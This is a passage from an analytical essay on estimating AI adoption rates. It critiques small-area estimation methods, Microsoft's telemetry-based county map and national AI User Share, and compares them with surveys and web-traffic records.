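The errors in the table are averages over many places. Suppose the county's true rate is 30 percent, perhaps because it has a university that the regression ignores. Over repeated surveys of 50 people, the direct estimate would average 30 percent and the composite would average 19 percent. The composite's typical error would be 11 points, compared with 6.5 for the direct estimate.

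In this example, the composite beats the direct estimate whenever the true rate lies within 8.6 points of the prediction. That covers about 97 percent of places if local deviations follow a bell curve. They may not, because a few places with a campus or a single dominant employer can deviate far more than a bell curve predicts. These may be the places a monitor most wants to find.

Shrinkage also makes the whole map look too even. Among 3,000 counties like this one, each with 50 respondents, about 70 would truly be more than 8 points above their predictions. The composite estimates would typically show none, so they would mislead a ministry that used them to count hot spots.

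One safeguard is to publish the direct estimate next to the composite and flag large gaps. Here the direct estimate is 15 points above the prediction. Chance and ordinary local variation would produce a gap that large, in either direction, in about one place in 20. The gap is a good reason to interview more people in the county, but weak evidence that the county is unusual.

### Starting from individual answers

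The Fay-Herriot model needs only an average and a sampling variance for each place, while multilevel regression with poststratification needs individual survey answers but can correct for unrepresentative respondents.

The regression predicts whether a person uses AI from characteristics such as age, education, sex and state. It is multilevel because it treats the state effects as draws from a common distribution, which pulls the estimated effect for a state with few respondents toward the average, much as in Fay-Herriot. The fitted model then predicts a rate for every type of person in every state. Four age groups, four education levels, two sexes and 51 states (counting Washington, DC) make 1,632 combinations, with an average of about three Pew respondents in each.

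Poststratification turns those rates into a figure for a place by weighting each type by its share of the local population, which the census supplies. A simplified version uses age alone. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66 percent of adults under 30 use chatbots, as do 61 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 42 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 23 percent of those 65 and over. Now take two invented counties:

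| | Under 30 | 30 to 49 | 50 to 64 | 65 and over | Estimated chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College county | 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 57% |
| Retirement county | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 41% |

Neither county has any survey respondents, so both figures are synthetic. They are right only if a 70-year-old in the retirement county is as likely to use a chatbot as a 70-year-old anywhere else. The full method relaxes this assumption by adding a local effect, but with two respondents per county, the estimated effect would stay close to zero.

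The method can correct only for characteristics with local population counts. Pew weights its national sample partly by how often people use the internet, using a benchmark from another national survey. A county estimate can't correct for frequency of internet use this way, even though it probably predicts AI use better than sex does.

Age patterns also go out of date. Pew Research Center (2026) publishes ChatGPT use by age for each year. Between 2025 and 2026 it rose from 58 to 61 percent among adults under 30, from 41 to 55 percent among those aged 30 to 49, and from 10 to 19 percent among those 65 and over. A monitor who scaled the 2025 rates up to the 2026 national total would put ChatGPT use at 57 percent in the college county and 33 percent in the retirement county. The 2026 rates give 52 and 36 percent, so the old age pattern overstates the gap by half. (Pew also changed its question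 in 2026, which may explain part of the shift.)

### Sectors in place of counties

Either method works for sectors too, with the monitor borrowing data from industries with similar tasks instead of from similar places. In a Fay-Herriot model, industries replace areas, and the predictors might be the share of staff who work at a computer or who have a degree. In poststratification, types of worker, defined by occupation, education and size of firm, replace types of person, and employment statistics give the number of workers of each type.

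But there are far fewer sectors than counties. With 20 industries and a regression that has three coefficients, the estimated scatter around the regression line has a standard error of about a third of the estimate. With 3,000 counties, it would be under 3 percent. The weights for sectors are therefore much less certain, and one odd industry can shift them all.

Sectors that a survey leaves out get purely synthetic figures. The EU business survey, for example, excludes hospitals and schools. A model fitted to private firms would predict the same AI adoption for a hospital as for a private firm with the same number of computer users, even though patient confidentiality and public purchasing rules may well slow adoption in hospitals.

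Estimates can also combine data across states and industries. US Census figures on business AI use by state have gaps where the bureau suppresses cells, and Poleg cautions in *Business AI use by state* that sampling variation limits comparisons between the remaining cells. A model could fill each missing cell with the national rate for its industry, but that would remove any real differences between states.

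Those differences may be worth keeping. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels measured workers' frequent AI use for each industry within each state. Output had grown more since 2020 in the state-industry cells with more AI use, but this pattern did not appear with a measure that varied only by industry. The paper presents these results as descriptive. The industry-only measure also came from employers rather than workers, which may partly explain why the results differ.

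### Microsoft's county map

*Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious use of small-area estimation for AI so far, a Microsoft map of all 3,143 US counties and county equivalents.

The data are telemetry, mostly from desktop and laptop computers. For each county, the team calculated the share of Microsoft users who used a major AI service such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot. They kept only "stable" users, those with at least 90 minutes of use in a month, and assigned users to counties by internet address, which is imprecise near county borders.

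The model treats each county's raw share as a draw from a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve that stays between 0 and 100 percent. The curve has a mean, which is the rate to be estimated, and a precision that grows with the number of users. For a mean of 30 percent, a precision of 50 gives a spread of 6.4 points and a precision of 1,000 gives 1.4, almost exactly the sampling errors of surveys of 50 and 1,000 people. A linking equation then predicts the mean:

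logit(mean) = national baseline + age and urbanicity + state effect + neighbor effect + leftover

The logit of a rate *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which lets the right-hand side take any value while the rate stays between 0 and 100 percent. The age predictors are the shares of residents under 17, aged 18 to 24 and over 65. Urbanicity is metropolitan, micropolitan (smaller towns) or rural. The neighbor effect moves the part of each county's estimate that age, urbanicity and state don't explain closer to the same part in adjacent counties. The model is thus related to the Fay-Herriot model, and Rao describes extensions of that model to nonlinear links and spatial dependence.

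How much an estimate relies on a county's own data varies. The estimate for Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, comes largely from its own data. Harding County, New Mexico, has only 635 people, so its estimate is based almost entirely on data from neighboring counties, its age mix and how urban it is.

All counties share one set of age and urbanicity coefficients, so a given share of 18-to-24-year-olds has the same effect whether they are students or soldiers. Small-area models usually assume a common relationship like this. *Small Area Estimation under Spatial Regimes* (2026), a paper on agricultural statistics, lets the relationship differ between groups of areas.

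In one of three adjustments after fitting the model, the team replaced the estimates for 268 counties, or 8.5 percent, with simpler ones based on age mix and state. The model's estimates for these counties were unreliable because of location errors, outlier cities or an implausible number of Microsoft users for the population. Most of the counties are small, with a median of about 12,000 working-age residents. The replacements are close to pure synthetic estimates, so if any of these counties was flagged because it really is unusual, the map no longer shows it.

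The team next adjusted for access to devices. A share of computer users is a poor guide to people who have only a phone, so the team scaled each county's figure using computer ownership, the ratio of smartphones to computers, broadband use and internet access. They list these inputs but do not give the formula.

Finally, the team calibrated the map by multiplying every county's figure by the same number, so that the average across counties, weighted by working-age population, equals Microsoft's national AI User Share, which was 31.3 percent for early 2026. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025), that figure starts from the share of Microsoft users who use AI and is scaled for computer ownership and mobile use.

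Statisticians call this kind of adjustment benchmarking, and official programs use it too. In the Census Bureau's poverty program, for instance, the estimates for children under 5 and for those aged 5 to 17 should add up to the estimate for everyone under 18. *Fully Bayesian Benchmarking for Small Area Models with Count Data* (2026) builds this constraint into the model.

Calibration passes any error in the total on to every county. If the true national share were 35 percent, each county figure would be about 11 percent too low, and the estimated gap of 16.7 points between metropolitan and rural counties should be 18.7, though ratios between counties would not change.

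Press coverage shows the effect of a change in the multiplier. Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) gives 36.3 percent for Maryland, 35.7 for Utah and 73.2 for Williamsburg, Virginia. Lichtenberg (2026), in *America’s new AI map shows something surprising*, gives 36.5, 35.9 and 73.7. Lichtenberg's figures are each about 0.6 percent higher, as one would expect if the two versions differed only in the national total.

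Multiplying every county's estimate by the same factor can push some above 100 percent when the total changes a lot. For example, rescaling the map this way to match Pew's 49 percent would put AI use in Williamsburg at 115 percent. Shifting every county by the same amount on the logit scale keeps estimates below 100 percent, and would put Williamsburg at roughly 85 percent.

Rescaling is also a poor way to update the map. The national figure rose to 33.0 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *微软报告* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Raising every county's estimate by the same 5 percent would assume that use grew as fast in college towns as elsewhere, even though many students go home during that quarter.

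### What the checks compare

Misra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independent county-level data on AI use, so they compared the model with refitted versions of itself. In the main check they refitted it 51 times, each time leaving out one state and predicting its counties from the age and urbanicity patterns of the rest. Across 1,602 counties, the predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full model's estimates and differed from them by 2.0 points on average.

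Both sides of that comparison come from Microsoft's telemetry, so the correlation would still be 0.88 if Microsoft's users in every county were twice as likely as their neighbors to use AI. The check does show that a county's age mix and urbanicity predict most of the variation in the final figures, and that the pattern holds in states the model was not fitted to.

Even that agreement is weaker than it seems, because the team applied the same device scaling to both sets of figures before comparing them. If, for example, half of the variation between counties (on a logarithmic scale) came from the scaling and was unrelated to the telemetry, a correlation of 0.76 between the model's outputs before scaling would be enough to produce the final 0.88.

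The check also covers only counties with more than 10,000 stable users, about half of the total. The model relies mostly on local data in these counties, so shrinkage matters least there. A more demanding test would take a county with 50,000 users, discard all but 50 at random, and see whether the model recovers the rate in the full data. Repeating this for hundreds of large counties would show how well shrinkage works, but it would not detect bias in the telemetry.

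The team also tested whether data from nearby counties improved the predictions. In each of the five most populous states, it removed connected blocks of counties, about a fifth of the state's total, and predicted their values with and without that data. Using neighbors reduced the error by 10 to 18 percent in California, Florida and Pennsylvania, but in Texas and New York the model without neighbors did as well or slightly better. Chance alone would produce an improvement in at least three of five states half the time, though the gains here were larger than the losses. The test was also harder than normal use, because counties in the middle of a removed block have no observed neighbors, whereas a county with sparse data usually does. On this evidence, neighbor smoothing helps a little in some places. The test left out thinly populated states such as Wyoming and the Dakotas, where the model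 relies on neighbors most.

Surveys offer a partial outside check on state-level estimates. The Shorenstein Center's *CHIP50 Report #116* (2025), based on a 50-state survey of nearly 21,000 people, found that half of US adults had used a major AI tool. West Virginia had the lowest rate, at 33 percent, and every other state was at 40 percent or above. Microsoft also ranks West Virginia last, at 20.8 percent. Although the two sources define use differently, both put the state at about two-thirds of the national rate. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only one state, and almost any model would rank a state that old and rural low.

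The sources agree less about which places rank highest. Use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude is highest relative to population in California, Washington, DC and Utah, according to Axios' *Arkansas' AI adoption is low* (2025). Microsoft also ranks Washington and Utah near the top but puts California behind Texas. Claude is only one product, and Anthropic counts how much people use it rather than how many people do, so both rankings could be right.

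Surveys support Microsoft's finding that AI use is higher in college towns, but they suggest a smaller difference. Misra and colleagues report that AI use in the counties with the most 18-to-24-year-olds is more than three times that in the counties with the fewest, and describe this as consistent with surveys by Pew and Gallup. In the invented example above, however, Pew's age-specific rates gave the college county only 1.4 times the chatbot use of the retirement county, even though the two had extreme age mixes. At those rates, even a county made up entirely of people under 30 would reach only 1.35 times the national rate, whereas Williamsburg's reported 73.2 percent is 2.3 times the national rate.

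Some of the difference must come from definitions, because Pew counts anyone who ever uses a chatbot, while Microsoft counts active users, who may skew younger. Students may also use AI more than other people their age. University computers and visitors could also inflate the telemetry, and the published checks can't separate these explanations.

Route Fifty reports that Microsoft planned to repeat the study after three months, partly to see how far use drops in college towns over the summer. The repeat may help show whether a college county's estimate rests mostly on its own telemetry or on the model's age predictor. The predictor comes from census data and won't change when students leave, so the estimate should fall in summer only if it rests mostly on telemetry.

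A survey designed around types of county would be a better check. The American Communities Project (2025) interviewed 5,489 adults, including 367 in college towns and 337 near military posts. A survey with that design that asked about AI could estimate the rate of use in each type of county to within about 5 points. That would be precise enough to tell whether college towns have twice the national rate and whether soldiers resemble students in their AI use.

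### Where the urban-rural gap comes from

Microsoft's most quoted finding is that 32.9 percent of working-age people in metropolitan counties use AI, compared with 16.2 percent in rural ones. The model uses how urban a county is as a predictor, so a skeptic might suspect that the gap comes from the model's assumptions.

The gap in AI use between urban and rural Microsoft users is a finding from the data, not a general assumption of the model. The model estimates the urbanicity coefficients from telemetry, and they would have been near zero if rural users had used AI as much as urban users of similar age. Pooling hundreds of rural counties gives a reasonably precise average even when each county has few users.

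Where a county has little telemetry, the model places its estimate near the average for rural counties in the same state with a similar age mix, so a low estimate is not separate evidence that people there use less AI. Axios (2026) reports that 13.1 percent of working-age adults in rural Minnesota use AI, compared with 28.4 percent in the state's metropolitan counties. The rural average is informative because it draws on many counties, but the estimate for one small county comes mostly from the model rather than from that county's own data.

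The size of the gap also depends on the device scaling, which happens after the model has run. Rural counties tend to have fewer computers and slower connections, so the scaling probably lowers their figures relative to cities. If it reduced rural figures by a quarter relative to metropolitan ones, the telemetry alone would show about 21.6 percent in rural counties against 32.9 in metropolitan ones, and about a third of the published gap would come from the scaling. The true share could be larger or smaller. Publishing the gap before and after each adjustment would show how much each one contributes.

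The scaling may be reasonable, since people without computers probably use AI less. But this part of the gap is an assumption about people whose use Microsoft can't see, so it deserves less confidence than the part Microsoft observed.

The county model omits income and education, although both are associated with AI use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66 percent of upper-income adults use chatbots, compared with 41 percent of lower-income adults, and the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, found that use rises with both education and income in a Census Bureau survey. If rural areas have fewer graduates, the rural coefficient will absorb the effect of education. This does little harm to the rural average, but a wealthy resort county with little data will get the same estimate as a poor farming county with the same age mix, in the same state and with similar neighbors.

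Juan Lavista Ferres, who directs the Microsoft lab behind the map, told Lichtenberg that a big gap remains after controlling for age and wealth. The technical report includes no test of this. Testing it would require the raw telemetry, because the model used urbanicity to produce many of the published county figures. A regression on those figures would partly recover the model's own urbanicity coefficient, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

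The 50-state survey, an independent source, also found that rural adults lag in AI use, according to Northeastern University, whose researchers worked on it. The direction of the gap therefore seems secure, but the factor of two is much less certain.

Even taken at face value, the gap between metropolitan and other counties explains little about the national figure. If every rural and micropolitan county rose to the metropolitan rate, national use would rise only from 31.3 to 32.9 percent, because few people live in those counties. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026) nonetheless partly attributes the country's modest world ranking, 21st, to uneven adoption.

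The same post reports that AI use averages 28.6 percent in counties with many young adults and 20.3 percent in the others. Both figures are below the national 31.3 percent, which would be impossible if they were averages over people. They must be averages over counties, with each county weighted equally, so they can't be compared directly with the metropolitan and rural figures, which are weighted by population.

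### Why industry correlations do not give sector use

Using their county figures, Misra and colleagues also found more AI use in counties with larger shares of jobs in professional services, information, finance and health care, and less in counties with more manufacturing, farming, construction or mining. They ran a separate regression for each industry, controlling for urbanicity, age and household income.

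These results describe counties, so they can't be read as adoption rates by sector. Suppose 10 percent of residents in one county work in health care and 30 percent of residents use AI, while in another county the figures are 20 and 34 percent. If each group used AI at the same rate in both counties, 66 percent of health workers and 26 percent of everyone else would use it. But the same figures would result if only 10 percent of health workers used AI in both counties, and use among everyone else was about 32 percent in the first and 40 percent in the second, perhaps because the second has a research university beside its hospital. The county figures alone aren't enough to tell which is true. Statisticians call the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages the ecological fallacy.

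The outcome, AI User Share, also includes AI use outside work. It covers everyone aged 15 to 64, including students and people without jobs, and it counts a recipe request at home the same as a contract drafted at the office. Many people also work in a different county from the one they live in.

The industry shares are also linked, because they add up to 100 percent. A county with a larger share of factory jobs must have a smaller share of something else, often professional services. When each industry has its own regression, the negative result for manufacturing could appear because counties with more factory jobs have fewer consultants and lawyers, even if factory workers used AI as much as other manual workers.

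## Estimating national use from device logs

Microsoft's US county map takes its national total from the company's AI User Share, the estimated share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Microsoft publishes this figure for 147 economies, far more than any official survey covers, so for many countries it is the only figure available.

The estimate starts from telemetry. Windows computers send Microsoft diagnostic data unless the user opts out, and the data show which AI services people visit. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, reduce the calculation to one line:

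AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

The full calculation has more steps. This is how it runs for an invented country:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active Windows users who visit an AI service | from the logs | 40% |
| Blend with the world average | 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 15 | 25% |
| Adjust for access to computers | 25 × 0.60 | 15% |
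| Estimate use on phones | 15 × 1.2 | 18% |
| Combine the two, removing overlap | 15 + 18 − 2.7 | 30.3% |

### From the logs to a national figure

For the first row, the researchers take everyone with at least 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month and count how many visited at least one of 19 AI tools. As Our World in Data points out, the 90 minutes include all activity, not just AI use. A single visit to a chatbot is enough to count someone as a user.

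The filter excludes people who rarely use Windows. Someone who opens an old laptop twice a month probably does most things on another device, so counting that person as a non-user would lower the share. But some light users spend little time on any device. The device count in the third row includes light users, so the formula applies the filtered share to them as well. If 80 of 100 users pass the filter and 32 of them use AI, the formula applies 40 percent to all 100. If only two of the other 20 use AI on any device, the true rate is 34 percent.

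The second row deals with people who opt out. Where a country's opt-in rate is below the world average, the researchers mix its AI share with the world's:

blended share = w × country's share + (1 − w) × world share

The weight *w* is the country's opt-in rate divided by the world average rate. In the invented country, 20 percent of users share their data, compared with 50 percent worldwide, so *w* is 0.4. With a world share of 15 percent, the country's share falls from 40 percent to 25 percent. Countries with above-average opt-in rates keep their own figure.

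Microsoft's rule resembles the shrinkage in small-area estimation, but its weight measures something other than sampling error. In the Fay-Herriot model, a place with a large sample keeps most of its own figure. A country with 10 million Windows users and a 20 percent opt-in rate supplies two million records, whose sampling error is negligible, so Fay-Herriot would leave the 40 percent almost unchanged. Fay-Herriot also pulls a place toward the prediction for similar places, while Microsoft's rule pulls a rich European country toward an average that includes India and Indonesia. Without the blend, the estimate for the invented country would be 46 percent instead of 30.

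To adjust for access to computers, the researchers count the Windows devices active each month and divide by Windows' share of the PC and tablet market. If a country has 8.1 million active Windows devices and Windows has 75 percent of the market, it has about 10.8 million devices, or 0.54 for each of its 20 million working-age people. In some countries this ratio exceeds 1, so the researchers rescale it:

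access factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) / (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

If the lowest ratio in the world were 0.04 and the 90th percentile 0.94, the invented country's factor would be 0.60. The floor of 0.1 keeps the factor above zero in countries with very few computers.

The researchers estimate phone use by multiplying desktop use by the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, taken from StatCounter, a web analytics company. With a ratio of 1.2, 15 percent desktop use gives 18 percent mobile use. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times its regional average, they use the regional average instead. This guards against outliers but makes estimates drop sharply just above the cutoff. In a region with an average ratio of 1, a country with 15 percent desktop use has an estimated total of 37.8 percent if its ratio is 1.79, but 27.8 percent if its ratio is 1.81.

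The last row corrects for people counted twice. The researchers assume that desktop and mobile use are statistically independent, so the overlap is 15 percent of 18 percent, or 2.7 points, and the total is 30.3 percent. The total would be 18 percent if every desktop user of AI also used it on a phone, and 33 percent if none did.

Independence between desktop and mobile use is hard to believe, since a person who uses a chatbot at a desk is surely more likely than others to have one on their phone. Misra and colleagues accept this and expect a slight overestimate, but it could be larger. If 60 percent of desktop users also used AI on a phone, the total would be 24 percent, and the estimate of 30.3 percent that assumes independence would be about a quarter too high. The possible error in percentage points is largest for countries at the top of the ranking. For example, desktop and mobile use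 of 45 percent each would give a total of 70 percent under independence and 45 percent with full overlap.

### The figures for mid-2026

In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 percent of the world's working-age people used generative AI, up from 17.8 percent a quarter earlier, according to a September 2026 report by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์. That is about a billion people. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 percent, followed by Singapore with 64.3 percent, while Ireland, France and Norway were all just under 50 percent. The Emirati newspaper البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) gives the same figure for the Emirates, while IT之家 gives the first-quarter figure of 70.1 percent. Use averaged 28.8 percent in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South.

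The share of people using AI in the United States rose by 1.7 points in the quarter to 33.0 percent, and the country stayed in 21st place. The headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) therefore fits the rank better than the share. MediaPost also describes the measure as how many people use AI daily, although one visit is enough to count. Microsoft's own *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports rising "intensity of use" in the leading economies, but its evidence is a measure of adoption, that 26 economies now have more than 30 percent of people using AI.

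The measurement period is also unclear. The quarterly reports define a user as someone who used a generative AI product "during the reported period", but their charts plot three-month averages. If the researchers average three monthly shares, the result will be lower than the share of people who used AI at any point in the quarter, because some people don't use it every month.

### Meng's identity

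Even perfect arithmetic can't repair logs that over-represent AI users. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for the error of any sample, random or not:

sample average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the records, ρ is the correlation between being in the records and using AI, and σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity. For a yes-or-no question with true share *p*, σ is √(p(1 − p)).

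The error equals the covariance between being recorded and using AI, divided by *f*. That covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by *f* gives the formula. Statisticians call the formula an identity because it holds however people came to be in the records.

Take a country with 20 million people of working age, 30 percent of whom use AI, and logs that cover 8 million of them. Then *f* is 0.4 and σ is 0.46. Suppose ρ is 0.05, as it would be if the logs covered 44 percent of AI users and 38 percent of everyone else. The error is

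0.05 × √(0.6 / 0.4) × 0.46 ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. A random sample of about 270 people would typically do as well as these 8 million records. Random sampling in a country this size keeps ρ at around 0.0002, and no amount of extra logging will bring it that low if AI users are more likely to be logged.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the logs, because it depends on people who aren't in them. But a monitor can use the formula to work out how unrepresentative the logs would have to be to produce a given error.

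### People who opt out

In the invented country, the logs show 40 percent of people using AI, and the opt-in blend lowers this to 25 percent. The lower figure would be right if AI users were twice as likely as other people to share their data, with opt-in rates of 32 and 16 percent. That is possible, but the reverse is at least as easy to imagine, since people who know how to turn off diagnostic data may be keener on new software than most. If AI users were half as likely to share their data, the true figure would be 57 percent, and the blend would have moved the estimate 15 points in the wrong direction.

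Misra and colleagues are right to worry about low opt-in rates. For a given correlation, the middle term in Meng's formula doubles when opt-in falls from 50 to 20 percent. But the formula doesn't show which way the error goes, and neither does the world average. In many offices, an administrator decides whether computers send diagnostic data, so opt-outs may partly reflect which employers are cautious about software in general.

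Microsoft's published table allows an indirect test for blending, because a heavily blended estimate should grow at about the world's pace whatever the country's own people do. Worldwide, the AI User Share rose by 18 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Of the 22 EU countries in the table, 20 grew by between 15 and 20 percent. Denmark went from 26.6 to 28.7 to 31.2 percent, Germany from 26.5 to 28.6 to 31.1, and Poland from 26.4 to 28.5 to 31.0. In Asia, by contrast, growth ranged from 6 percent in China to 43 percent in South Korea.

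Misra and colleagues report that opt-in rates are especially low in parts of Europe, so their blending rule would make growth there look uniform. Europeans also use the same products and read much the same news, which could produce similar growth without any blending. If blending is the cause, the table would hide a surge in a single country. A jump from 40 to 50 percent in the invented country's logs would raise its blended figure by only four percentage points.

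### Macs, phones and missing tools

The formula also assumes that Windows users are as likely to use AI as people with other computers. If Macs made up 30 percent of a country's computers and their owners were one and a half times as likely to use AI, the desktop figure would be 13 percent too low. If Macs made up only 5 percent, it would be 2 percent too low. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that behavior in Microsoft products may not match behavior elsewhere.

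Age causes a smaller mismatch. The device count includes computers that belong to retired people, but the researchers divide it by the population aged 15 to 64, so a country with many older computer owners gets a ratio that is too high. They justified the age limit partly with a Pew finding that only 6 percent of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT. By 2026, Pew found that 23 percent of that age group used chatbots.

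The assumption about phones is the weakest. It treats a ratio of web traffic as a ratio of people. If everyone in a country owns both a computer and a phone, uses AI equally readily on each, and opens twice as many web pages on the phone, the traffic ratio is 2. The formula then estimates twice as many mobile AI users as desktop ones, even though the numbers are equal. Much AI use on phones also happens in apps, which a ratio of web traffic doesn't cover. And in countries where most people have only a phone, the formula bases its estimate of their AI use on the minority who own a computer, who tend to be richer and better educated. Misra and colleagues call their mobile assumptions difficult to validate and suggest adding data from companies that track app use and web traffic.

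Errors in the list of tools all make the estimate too low. The 19 tools include Russian, Korean and Chinese services as well as American ones, but not Doubao, the chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, or its Chinese rival Kimi. People who use only Doubao are therefore not counted, though those who also use DeepSeek are, because DeepSeek is on the list.

A list of chatbots also misses AI that works inside other products, such as a writing assistant in a word processor, an AI answer above search results or a coding agent in a programmer's editor. Microsoft reports that the number of GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to software) associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. The world's AI User Share rose by less than three points over roughly the same period. Most of the programmers using these agents were probably already counted as users,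 so the omission matters more for measuring how much people use AI than for measuring how many people use it.

### The floor under the poorest countries

The 0.1 in the access formula makes almost no difference to rich countries and a great deal to poor ones. Using the same invented ratios, here is what it does:

| Devices per working-age person | Access factor | Factor divided by actual ratio |
|---|---|---|
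| 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.1 |

Misra and colleagues added the constant because estimates for countries with few devices could otherwise be unrealistically low. Their concern is reasonable, since many people may share one computer at home or in an internet café. But the size of the constant is a judgment, and the choice affects one of their main findings.

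That finding concerns the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among those with enough data for their own estimate. Economies without enough data get a regional average. In these 15, an average of 9 percent of working-age people use AI. Dividing by the share of people who are online gives 23 percent, higher than the 20 percent elsewhere. Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier in these countries is access and that demand already exists.

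The floor alone could produce much of this. In a hypothetical country with four devices per 100 people, where 30 percent of people are online, 30 percent of Windows users use AI, and mobile use equals desktop use, the formula with the floor gives a national figure of 5.9 percent, or 20 percent of people online. With the actual device ratio, it gives 2.4 percent, or 8 percent of people online, which contradicts the claim about hidden demand that the higher figure supports.

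The researchers checked their results against Google searches for "ChatGPT" and named Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama as having exceptionally high search interest. Microsoft estimates that AI use among people online is above average in Pakistan, Panama and Nepal, but well below the 20 percent average in Peru (16 percent) and Sri Lanka (12 percent), so the comparison only weakly supports the finding.

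### The United States against surveys

Microsoft put US use at 31.3 percent for the first quarter of 2026, while Pew found that year that 49 percent of adults use chatbots. The gap widens when the age groups are matched, because Pew's figure includes people aged 65 and over, who use chatbots least. Without them it would be about 57 percent. Pew's question sets no time limit, which must explain part of the difference, but it could explain the whole 26-point gap only if many people who say they use chatbots go months without opening one.

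The Real-Time Population Survey is a tighter test of Microsoft's figure because it asks about use at work. In November 2025, 41 percent of US workers used generative AI for their job. Roughly 72 percent of Americans aged 15 to 64 have a job, so these workers make up about 29 percent of the age group. Microsoft's figure for the second half of 2025 was slightly lower, at 28.3 percent, though it should also include students and people who use chatbots only at home. Counting only workers who had used AI for their job in the previous week still gives 25 percent of the age group.

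Microsoft's US figure is more likely to be too low than the survey's estimate is to be too high. The survey did well in its 2024 checks, and its estimate would have to be badly wrong to explain the whole gap. The overlap assumption raises Microsoft's figure, so the errors that lower it, perhaps from Macs, phone apps or opt-outs, must add up to more than the gap.

Microsoft's ranking of countries is also doubtful. It placed France (47.8 percent), the UK (42.2), the Netherlands (42.1) and Sweden (36.1) above the United States in early 2026. In the seven-country survey by Bick and colleagues, covering the same months, 43 percent of US workers used generative AI for their job, and no European country surveyed was above 36 percent. For both results to be right, Europeans would have to use AI far more than Americans do outside work.

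Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) concludes from the ranking that leading in AI infrastructure and frontier models doesn't by itself produce broad adoption. That may be right, but the worker survey suggests that the country it uses as an example is ahead of most of the countries ranked above it.

### The DeepSeek jump

Device logs are much better for estimating changes in use than levels of use. Access to computers and the ratio of mobile to desktop traffic hardly change in a few months, so an error in either one skews the earlier and later estimates by about the same proportion.

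In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot that competed with the best American ones, which face restrictions in China. China's AI User Share rose from 8 to 20 percent within months, while the US figure stayed at around 25 percent. A change in Microsoft's logging or data cleaning is therefore unlikely to have caused the Chinese rise.

Few surveys could have caught this so quickly. If researchers have kept the logs, they can also add a new service to the list and recalculate earlier months, whereas a survey can't be rerun for a past month. But Microsoft plots a three-month rolling average, which shows changes more slowly. A jump from 8 to 20 percent in a single month would appear as 12, then 16, then 20.

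Misra and colleagues estimated that China had more than 195 million users, based on a rate of 20 percent, and wrote that the growth appeared to be sustained. But the table in the same paper gives China 15.4 percent, probably because it averages data going back to late 2024, before DeepSeek's release. Later reports give 16.3 percent for the second half of 2025 and 16.4 percent for early 2026, which would be about 160 million people. These later figures are inconsistent with use staying at 20 percent.

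Chinese use may have fallen back once the excitement passed, or people may have moved to Doubao and other services that Microsoft doesn't track. Such a move would also affect Microsoft's estimate that DeepSeek has 89 percent of the Chinese market, since that figure can only be a share of the tools Microsoft tracks. Microsoft warns that its data are partial for China and limited for Russia and Iran.

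A survey provides a rough check on Microsoft's estimate for China. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet users twice a year, estimated that the country had 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024 and 515 million in June 2025. Both sources show use at least doubling in about half a year, but the survey, which covers more ages and products, has a total more than two and a half times Microsoft's.

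Logs also can't show why use rose. The cause was fairly obvious in China but less so in South Korea, where the AI User Share rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later. Microsoft credits government policy, models that handle Korean better, and a craze for turning photos into images in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. These all happened within a few months of each other, so a national total can't separate their effects.

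## Web traffic and AI companies' own records

Microsoft's logs are one of several commercial records of AI use. Traffic-analysis firms estimate how many people visit AI websites, network operators log the services their customers connect to, and AI companies record activity on their own products.

| Record | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Website-traffic estimate | Visits and visitors to AI websites | Most use in apps, AI inside other products, business interfaces |
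| Network operator's log | Connections from its customers to an AI service | Other operators' customers, the number of people behind each connection |
| AI company's own record | Accounts, conversations or tokens on its own service | Rivals' products, models that people run on their own machines |

Web traffic firms estimate total traffic from a sample. Semrush, which supplies data to the World Bank, combines browsing data from large panels of internet users with data from tracking code on websites and web server records. Its software uses these to estimate visits and visitors for each country.

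A network operator can also see connections from apps. When a phone opens a chatbot app, it looks up the service's address and connects to it, and the operator can log both steps. Encryption hides what the person does in the app. A household or office usually shares one connection, so the operator can't tell from the log how many people used the service. Some apps also connect in the background when nobody is using them. AI inside a word processor doesn't show up in the log, because the device connects only to the word processor's maker, whose servers call the model.

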